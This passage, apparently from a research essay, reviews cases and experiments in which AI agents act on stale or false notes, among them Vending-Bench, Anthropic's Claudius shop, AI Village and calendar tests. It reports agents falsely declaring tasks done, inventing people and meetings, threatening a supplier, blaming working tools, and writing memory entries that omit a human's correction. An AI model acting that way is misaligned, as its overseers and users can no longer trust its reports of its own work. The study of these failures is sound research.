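The contrary evidence was that every search for the TEA failed. Google doesn't give the length of each search or explain what ended it. A failed search is weak evidence, so some persistence was reasonable. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that an item exists and thinks it equally likely to be in any of 20 places. After it has searched ten of them without success, it should still be about 90% sure. After 19, it should be 49% sure. But the agent can only lower its confidence this way if it remembers where it has looked. An agent whose summary keeps "find the TEA" and drops the list of searched places will start again at 95%.

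Google's researchers call it "context poisoning" when false claims about the game get into many parts of the context, such as the goals and the summary, and take a very long time to remove. The agent then pursues impossible or irrelevant goals. In one example, it planned to enter a house and come out again in the hope that a guard outside would have moved. Correcting one copy of a false claim does little good if the agent reads another copy on the next turn. The second instance of Gemini, which criticized the agent, was not a reliable safeguard, and Google names it as one source of these fixations. It read the same context as the agent, so it had no independent evidence.

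Google also blames context poisoning for Gemini's plan to let every Pokémon in its team faint instead of trying to leave the area on foot. When the whole team faints, the player returns to the nearest Pokémon Center and loses half their money. Google doesn't identify the false claim behind the plan or describe what the game showed at the time, so this case is much weaker evidence about notes than the search for the TEA.

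Some of the repetition may have been due to the length of the context more than to false claims. When the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google's researchers call this observation anecdotal, but it resembles the copying that Xiong and colleagues found in agents that reread their past runs.

Zhang also changed the harness during the first run. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a blog post from that period, quotes him saying he edited the prompt to discourage plans that crossed several floors, because Gemini was "developing hallucinations". So Gemini could have dropped a false claim because Zhang stepped in. But when Gemini was stuck in a maze and he told it directly to stay on that floor and solve it, it left the floor anyway.

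### Orders that had not arrived

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, tested nine models on running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and ordered stock from suppliers by email. At each step it received the last 30,000 tokens of its history, and it could read and write to three kinds of storage. A second agent did the physical work, such as stocking the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

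All the models had runs that went wrong, usually in the same way.

1. The agent ordered products and received an email with an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, it assumed that the products had arrived.
3. It told the second agent to stock the machine.
4. The second agent reported an error, because the delivery was due later that day.
5. The first agent looked for some other explanation of the error.

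The email was accurate, but the agent turned "expected on this date" into "delivered on this date". It could have recovered by waiting for the email that announces a delivery or by checking the inventory again later. The table shows four of the runs.

| Model | What the agent acted on | Evidence against it | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The order had arrived, so the system must have failed | Errors from the second agent | It declared the business closed and never resumed work |
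| o3-mini | The order had arrived | The products were still in transit | It stopped calling tools correctly for about 1,300 messages, until the run ended |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | The supplier had taken the money and sent nothing | The products were in the inventory | It was still threatening the supplier when the fees had used up its money |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | The business had failed | The date on a delivery email | After more than 800 messages, it noticed the date, restocked and made some sales |

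The daily fee continued after Claude 3.5 Sonnet had "closed" the business, which was a second piece of contrary evidence. The model took the fee as theft and wrote to the FBI, though its account still held 476 of its 500 dollars. It had also misremembered its instructions, thinking it would fail after ten days without sales, when the actual limit was ten consecutive days without paying the fee.

Claude 3.5 Haiku had checked the inventory only once, before the products came, so its belief rested on an observation that had been correct but was now outdated. Haiku sent the supplier a new demand every day, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. The Gemini 2.0 Flash agent recovered by rereading an email it had already seen and noticing that the email was dated after the failed attempt to restock.

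Backlund and Petersson don't report that any of these beliefs came from the agents' stored notes. In many runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day but never read the summaries back, so they could not have misled it. The false claims were probably in the agents' own recent messages. The prompt contained only the last 30,000 tokens, so a claim that lasted for weeks presumably survived because the agent kept repeating it. Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models stick to answers they can see they gave may therefore be more relevant here than the experiments with stored notes.

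Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the failures came from a full context window. For each model, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the history reached the 30,000-token limit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after that point, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before it. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two averages was 0.167, and they conclude that growing input length can't be the only cause of the failures.

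That correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling after 25 days but took 111 days to fill its window. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even this wouldn't show that a full window causes failure, because a model that uses few tokens per simulated day both fills its window and stops selling later. In a more direct test with GPT-4o mini, agents allowed longer prompts did worse. This suggests that a larger window alone would not have prevented the failures.

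All nine models are now old. According to *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, Andon Labs has since extended its simulation to a full year and to several competing agents.

### A meeting that never took place

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, dealt with customers on Slack and had a tool for keeping notes.

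On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius said it had discussed restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. Anthropic reports that no such person existed. When a real Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. That night it claimed to have signed a contract at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't do that, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

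Claudius's notes then described a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place. According to the notes, Claudius learned at the meeting that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius gave employees this explanation and went back to normal work.

The note about the invented meeting came at the end of the episode and may have helped to end it. Anthropic doesn't describe Claudius receiving any evidence against it afterward, so this isn't an example of an agent trusting a note over an observation. The claim about Sarah comes closer, because Claudius stood by it after a correction, but Anthropic doesn't report whether that claim was ever in the notes. The invented meeting does show that an agent can write a note about an event that never happened, in which case a provenance link would have nothing to point to.

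Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered. It adds that Claudius had found some real deception in the setup, such as its "email" actually being Slack.

### Broken tools at AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment in which agents based on many models work toward broad goals for months. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*, an essay by Kozobarich and Horwitz, describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro came to blame its mistakes on broken software. Both are regular viewers with no formal connection to the project, and they call their essay far from rigorous.

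Gemini 2.5 Pro led the other agents in a week-long debugging session that recorded 26 bugs. The project's director then told the agents that their problems were mainly user error. Gemini accepted this and wrote in its memory that all the failures it had named were "flawed constructs born from my own mistakes". But during a later chess tournament, it again reported "game-breaking bugs" to the staff. When they suggested workarounds, it withdrew.

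The agent could also treat contrary evidence as further proof of what it already believed. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a chat icon on its toolbar that did not exist. When it clicked where the icon should have been, the calculator opened. This was evidence against the icon, but it became known as the "chat-to-calculator bug". Gemini still had access to the real chat and was using it to tell the other agents that it couldn't reach them.

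The Bayesian rule helps explain why this kind of belief is hard to dislodge, because under it a contrary reading counts for less the more often the tool errs. If the agent's notes described a tool as wrong half the time, the tool's readings would carry no information. So a stored claim that the tools are broken makes evidence against every other note look weaker, as well as evidence that the tools work.

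In 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a manifesto claiming "irrefutable proof" of a hostile adversary inside the system. According to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, the staff asked the other agents to help it over chat.

1. Several agents told Gemini that it might be wrong and that the problem was in its own reasoning.
2. Gemini wanted to dismantle its firewall and to prove its case with a network tool that its developers had abandoned in 2005. The others urged it not to.
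3. Gemini followed their advice, left the firewall alone, and concluded that everything worked.

This took nine minutes. By the end of the day, Gemini's memory contained the full correction, and it was still there a week later. The agent also started to pursue the project's goals again. But it continued to misclick and now blamed bugs instead of an adversary.

That outcome is some evidence against the notes being the main cause of the problem. If they had been, replacing the false claim with a correction should have stopped the agent from blaming its tools. Instead, Gemini seems prone to blaming its tools, which produces new false claims whatever its memory contains. The TEA may be a similar case, since Gemini could recall it from its weights even after a correct summary. Still, the correction did get the agent back to work, so the content of its memory probably mattered too.

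According to AI Digest's profile *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, the agent had real difficulties with text input and its browser, but it blamed the tools before checking and took back its claims only when shown logs. In one test of a website, it reported that the search and filters were "completely broken" and later admitted that its method was flawed.

When the director attributed Gemini 3 Pro's bug reports to a habit of Gemini models, the agent asked for a human volunteer to reproduce the bugs. The volunteer couldn't, and the agent dropped the claim. However, its memory recorded that it had disproved the bugs through its own testing, and left out the director's message. A later session would read this as a record of the agent's careful work, with no sign that a person had corrected it. *When Memory Becomes Authority* measured the same loss of a claim's source under controlled conditions.

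Kozobarich and Horwitz also write that agents running on Claude models, which had usually been reliable, gradually accepted Gemini's reports and stopped attempting tasks they could do. At one point the agents agreed, wrongly, that the staff had not spoken to them in two months.

The agents' visible reasoning doesn't establish what they believed. For a time, both Gemini models' visible reasoning described the problems as misclicks, while their messages and memories still reported bugs. Kozobarich and Horwitz suspect that a separate, smaller model rewrites the reasoning before viewers see it.

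### Results from a script that had been stopped

*Compaction as Epistemic Failure* (2026) gives the clearest report of how one session reads another's notes, from a developer who used Claude Code in July 2026. The developer had asked it to run a script that sent queries to an online service and was supposed to save the answers in a file.

1. The terminal showed successful answers to the first two queries, A1 and A2.
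2. A time limit stopped the script before it could save them.
3. Claude Code compacted the session. The summary listed A1 and A2 as completed, with specific values, and did not mention that the script had been stopped.
4. A new session, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.7, read the summary and treated both results as confirmed.
5. The developer mentioned the results in a separate chat with Claude, which also accepted them.
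6. The developer opened the output file. It contained no successful results and eleven failed queries.

The new session could easily have read the file, which contradicted the claim, but it never did, so this is a failure to look. Even a careful reader would not have spotted the problem from the summary, because it left out the detail that mattered. The false claim lasted until a person checked the file. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* quotes an AI Village agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 that described the same habit: "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it."

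The full title of the developer's paper claims that such tools "fabricate" results, which overstates the evidence. The service apparently answered the first two queries, so the summary's mistake was to present the answers as saved. The paper also doesn't explain how eleven failures came to be in a file the script had not yet written. They may have come from another run.

The paper calls the failure reproducible and gives instructions for repeating it, but it reports only this one instance. The developer found three other failures in the same two days that seemed to follow the same pattern. In one, a database had failed to synchronize for twenty days, and the model reported that synchronization was working because no error had appeared in its context. It is unknown whether Claude Code generally ignores the signal that a command was cut short, because Anthropic doesn't publish enough detail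 about how Claude Code writes summaries.

### One business that counted

Most of these reports describe a few memorable failures and give no idea of how many sessions went well. Takase's *It's Not a Missing Rule* (2026) tries to provide counts. Takase is a two-person Japanese calligraphy business that uses about a dozen specialized agents, all running on Claude models. Each agent starts its session by reading shared documents, which are its only memory.

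Takase had language models read about 4,000 recorded conversations from February to July 2026 and extract every failure that a person or a part of the system had caught, which yielded roughly 1,900. In the larger of two samples, 22% of conversations contained at least one such failure. Only 2.8% of these failures happened because the agent lacked the relevant rule or fact. In about 92%, the prompt contained the rule or fact in full, and the agent either didn't apply it or overrode it. This fits the FrozenLake result, in which GPT-4o could identify stale notes but often failed to use that ability during play.

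The counts cover failures of all kinds, so they don't give a rate for trust in stale notes. Takase also checked the labels against the evidence the models had quoted and found only 44% fully sound, but a second analysis supported the finding that the knowledge was usually present.

Two of Takase's incidents concern stale notes. In one, the staff had corrected a fact in three documents, but the prompt still contained an outdated banner from a fourth place, and the agent followed the banner. In the other, agents loaded files of accumulated notes at the start of every session. A confidently worded but outdated note led them to skip the search that would have corrected it, or to give the note more weight than the search result.

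Takase corrected one of its claims after publication. It had reported that, of 19 cases in which agents redid work the team had already done, people caught 14, automatic checks caught 5, and written self-check rules caught none. But it had found those cases by searching for corrections a person had made. When a written rule works, there is no mistake to correct, so this search couldn't have found those successes. The same bias affects every case here, since an agent that checks a note and quietly fixes it gives nobody a reason to write a report.

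Takase now deletes every copy of a refuted claim in the same edit as the correction. It has also removed the accumulated notes from the files, and its agents look up the current state of their work at the source when they need it. Particular incidents prompted this second change, and Takase has no figures on how much it helped.

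## Whether newer models check their notes more often

Companies replace their models every few months, so some of the behavior in these experiments may already have changed. If newer models check their notes more often on their own, the shop's developer could just wait for the next upgrade. Researchers have counted how often agents check their notes and have compared old models with new ones, but rarely in the same experiment.

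### A test that would answer the question

With the shop agent, such a test could go like this.

1. The researcher writes one notes file, with some notes that are stale and some that still hold, and gives every model the same text. If each model wrote its own notes, one might check more often only because its notes were vaguer.
2. She runs successive models of similar size from one developer in one harness, with the same prompts, tools and reasoning settings.
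3. She counts how often each agent calls the inventory tool before it acts on "40 units in stock". This is c in the formula for false promises.
4. She separately counts how often the agents still follow the note after they see the 0, which is d.

A researcher comparing older and newer models needs to include notes that are still accurate, because more checking is not always better. A newer model that had learned which notes matter could check less often and still make fewer mistakes.

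She would also need about 360 runs per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a checking rate of 30% from one of 40% at the usual 5% significance level. With 25 runs per model, she could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points or more.

No published experiment appears to meet all of these conditions, though several meet some of them.

### Two Gemini models in one game

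Joel Zhang, whose agent finished Pokémon Blue, later raced Google's Gemini 3 Pro against its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. As he explains in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*, both models played Pokémon Crystal, a later game in the series, live on stream, and both used his harness.

Gemini 3 Pro won easily, collecting all 16 badges and beating Red, the hidden last opponent. Accounts differ on how far Gemini 2.5 Pro got. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that it earned four badges and that Gemini 3 Pro was at least twice as fast, perhaps eight times. Aigazine reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in about 42,108 turns, compared with 24,178 for Gemini 3 Pro. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had only four badges, it had not finished, so the 42,108 figure may be a projection.

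Zhang's prompt told the agent to go by what it observed rather than its training data, which might be wrong or describe another version of the game. Readers discussed this instruction in a thread that alphabetting opened under the post's title, where they quoted Zhang on a shutter puzzle that the agent struggled with. When he asked the model about the puzzle in a separate chat, it usually gave the correct solution. He concluded that the prompt can keep the agent from using what it learned in training and make it discover things for itself.

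The puzzle shows that an instruction can make an agent test what it could have recalled, though the test was wasted effort because the learned answer was right. But the puzzle is only indirect evidence about notes, because the conflict was between learned knowledge and the game. Badge and turn totals also don't measure how often either agent compared its notes with the screen. Gemini 3 Pro could have won because it planned or read the screen better, even if it checked its notes less often.

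Each model also had only one run. One reader in the thread suggested that Gemini 3 Pro's training data could include accounts of where Gemini 2.5 Pro had struggled, since Google had publicized the earlier runs. Another proposed editing the game to change the puzzle's solution, which would show whether a model relies on memory or on observation. Zhang could apply the same idea to notes by adding one outdated note to both agents' notes and counting the turns until each agent tested it.

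Other Pokémon runs are even harder to compare. Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026) point out in *The PokeAgent Challenge* that the well-known runs by Claude, Gemini and GPT-5 used different games, harnesses and measures of success, so nobody can tell how much of a result is due to the model. They held a competition with a standard version of the task, and no frontier model made real progress in it without a sophisticated harness.

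### Counted checks in successive models

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) comes closer to a count of how often models run checks. It tested seven models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that an agent completes by typing commands on a computer. After each turn in which an agent edited something, the paper looked for a recognized checking command before the next edit or the end of the run. Two of the models, Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max, are successive versions from Alibaba.

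Whether the newer model checks its notes more often depends on which checks count. If only checks in a later turn count, the older model checked 9.7% of its edits and the newer one 8.7%. If checks in the same turn as the edit also count, the older model checked 10.3% and the newer one 16.5%. The newer model may be more careful, or it may put more commands into one turn. Differences within a generation were about as large, with DeepSeek V4-Flash checking 13.3% of its edits and the larger V4-Pro 9.5%.

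Reminders seem to matter more than the model version. When the harness added a reminder after an edit, agents made a check within two turns 58–72% of the time, depending on the model. The rate without reminders counts checks made before the next edit, so the two measures are not identical, but the gap is wide.

These checks covered the agent's own recent work, such as whether an edited program still runs. An agent that tests its code diligently may still never check whether an older note, such as a stock count from Monday, is still accurate.

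*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) compares what different generations of models from four families save in their notes. When a user made a claim the agents should have challenged, the latest models saved it in 10.1–29.6% of runs and their predecessors in 18.4–62.1%. So newer models may start with fewer false notes. But across the models, runs that saved the claim still failed 28.4 percentage points more often than runs on the same task that left it in the first chat. The experiment doesn't show whether newer agents would check a false note after saving it.

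How much a better model helps can also depend on how the system stores its notes. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), researchers asked agents about stored facts after 8 sessions and again after 50. Using a stronger model eliminated the loss of accuracy over time when the model managed its own notes, but not when the system retrieved passages by search or repeatedly rewrote its notes. Presumably, even a stronger model can't recover a fact that is missing from the text it receives.

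### Models tested side by side

The controlled studies of notes mostly compare models that were current at the same time. Nakayashiki's stale-prohibition experiments gave every model the same notes, prompts and lookups, which meets most of the conditions, but they did not compare successive models. The table shows how often each model opened the record behind the outdated note when it chose its own two lookups. Each figure comes from 25 episodes.

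| Model | Pricing, first run | Pricing, new wording | Purchasing | Purchasing, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 76% | 40% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 12% | 80% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12% | 24% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 32% | 24% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8% | 12% | 12% | 0% |

Haiku 4.5 belongs to an earlier generation than the other two Claude models. Sonnet 5 checked its notes far more often than Haiku in the pricing scenario but less often in the purchasing scenario. Haiku is also the smallest of the three, so neither comparison isolates the effect of age.

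Opus 5 opened the record in 1 of 100 episodes, the lowest rate of the six models. In a later test, where a line in the notes described the kind of record to verify first, it opened the record every time. Its low rate therefore reflects what it looked at in the first test, and it may check often in other settings.

Even a single model's checking rate can be unstable. For example, Sonnet 5's fell by 40 points between two runs of the pricing scenario. If the true rate had stayed the same, a gap this large would appear in about one comparison in a hundred. With six models to compare, chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. The runs also differed in the order of the episodes and the random choice of wordings. Nakayashiki had requested the model by a general name instead of a dated version, so Anthropic could have changed the model behind the name. In that case, the runs would have tested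 two successive versions, and the later one checked less.

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) also ran six models in one harness and counted their checks. The agents used small simulated services, including a calendar.

1. The agent scheduled an event and entered the participants in a field called "attendees", as the calendar required.
2. The calendar silently renamed the field "guests". The tool description that the agent received from then on listed the new name.
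3. The user asked for another event.
4. If the agent used "attendees" again, the calendar accepted the request, ignored the unknown field and stored an event without participants.

Other versions changed what a number meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest. When the documentation was complete, agents that had not done the earlier task completed 88–100% of the final tasks, depending on the type of change. Agents with outdated experience completed 26–49%, and in 347 of 348 failed runs they told the user the task was done.

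An agent could catch the error by searching the documentation before it wrote or by reading the stored event afterward. At most 6% of the experienced agents searched first. Qwen3.8-Flash read the event back after every write and nearly always recovered, while MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Inkling never read it back when the documentation was complete. Of the 97 runs in which an agent made the old request and then read back the result, 94 ended with a correction. Agents that checked also mostly acted correctly in Nakayashiki's experiments.

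Xu and colleagues also had agents write what they had learned to a notes file and start a new session with it, instead of keeping the earlier task in the conversation. Between 60% and 73% of these files recorded the outdated field or value. Agents working from the notes searched the documentation in 24–34% of runs, compared with 2% when the earlier task was still in the conversation. The researchers didn't test why. A developer who switched from long conversations to a notes file could see more checking without any change to the model.

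No two of these six models are successive versions of the same model, so the wide range of read-back rates doesn't show whether newer models check their notes more often. But a developer who switches from one company's model to another's could find that her agent checks its notes far more or far less often.

Experiments that put the note and the current fact in one prompt might show whether newer models use the evidence better, though they don't measure checking. In Sun and Zhang's frozen-lake game, unchecked notes hurt GPT-4o, the oldest of the four main models, the most. The other models came from several companies, so age is only one possible reason. Hu and Ramachandran compared sizes within one generation and found that larger models resisted a plain stale note better but followed a falsely dated one more. They contrast this with earlier work in which larger models held out better when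 a user openly pushed them to change an answer. A model can become harder to mislead in one way and easier in another, so a test with a single note would detect only one of these changes.

### A changed instruction can look like a changed model

The largest changes in checking came from instructions. When Xu and colleagues put a sentence in the system prompt telling agents to check the documentation before writing, the agents did so in 98% of the earlier tasks but 4% of the final ones. Success on the final tasks fell from 46% without the instruction to 29% with it. When the researchers used the same models but put the instruction next to the user's final request, every agent searched, and success rose to 99%.

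If a company released a new model and, in the same update, moved a sentence about checking notes closer to the request, users would see an agent that checks far more often and would probably credit the model. *From Model Scaling to System Scaling* (Gu, 2026) argues that a reported model score usually measures the model and its harness together. It cites SWE-agent, a coding agent whose designers substantially raised its benchmark results by redesigning its tools without changing the model.

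Harnesses also handle notes differently. Gu compares three of them. His own, CheetahClaws, stores a confidence and a date with each note and uses both to rank notes and settle conflicts. Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, infer how far to trust a note from how often the agent uses it. Claude Code also searches the live files when it needs more detail than its stored guidance gives. An agent that opens a file for some other reason may discover that its note about the file is stale.

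The instruction that comes with Anthropic's memory tool doesn't ask Claude to check its notes against the present state. If Anthropic added that request, both old and new Claude models might check more, even if the shop's developer changed nothing. A researcher who tested the old model before the revision and the new one after it would measure the combined effect of the new instruction and the new model.

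Running both models with both instructions would separate them. The checking rates in this table are invented.

| | Old instruction | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 10% | 50% |
| New model | 15% | 55% |

Comparing the old product with the new one would show a rise from 10% to 55%, but only 5 of those 45 points would come from the model.

The two instructions might not affect both models equally, though. Nakayashiki's system prompt calls the inherited notes "generally reliable" and tells the agent to reason from them, while Zhang's prompt told the agent to trust what it observed. If newer models follow instructions more closely, they could check less than their predecessors under the first prompt and more under the second. The experiment would then need to report a rate for each prompt, because an average would hide the difference.

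Checking more often also helps only if the check can reveal the problem. In one version of the calendar test, the documentation gave the range of a number but not its meaning. The instruction beside the request again made every agent search, but success was 25%, about the same as the 23% without the instruction. A count of tool calls alone would therefore not distinguish useful searches from useless ones. Telling agents to read back what they had stored raised success to 69%, but they needed more than three times as many model calls as agents with valid experience. Even where the old experience still held, the instruction to search raised the number of model calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6 and the input text by 40%.

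Giving every model the same notes creates another problem, because the way researchers write the notes can change how often agents check. Xu and colleagues compared agents that had done an earlier task themselves with agents that received a record of it written by the researchers. Of the agents that had done the earlier task, 30% read back the result of the next task. Of those given a written record, 84% did so when the record included a read-back step and 17% when it did not. The agents copied the procedure along with the content. A researcher whose notes happened to include a read-back step could wrongly conclude that all current models check carefully.

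She could avoid this by having the older model do the earlier work and giving its notes, unedited, to both models. This also matches a real upgrade, when a new model inherits its predecessor's files. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) reports that raw histories, retrieved passages, model-written notes and structured records each caused different problems for a new model, and recommends small evaluations right after the switch. Those evaluations test whether the new model can still use the old notes, so if the shop's developer ran one while the mugs were still in stock, an agent that repeated "40 units in stock" without calling the inventory tool would pass.
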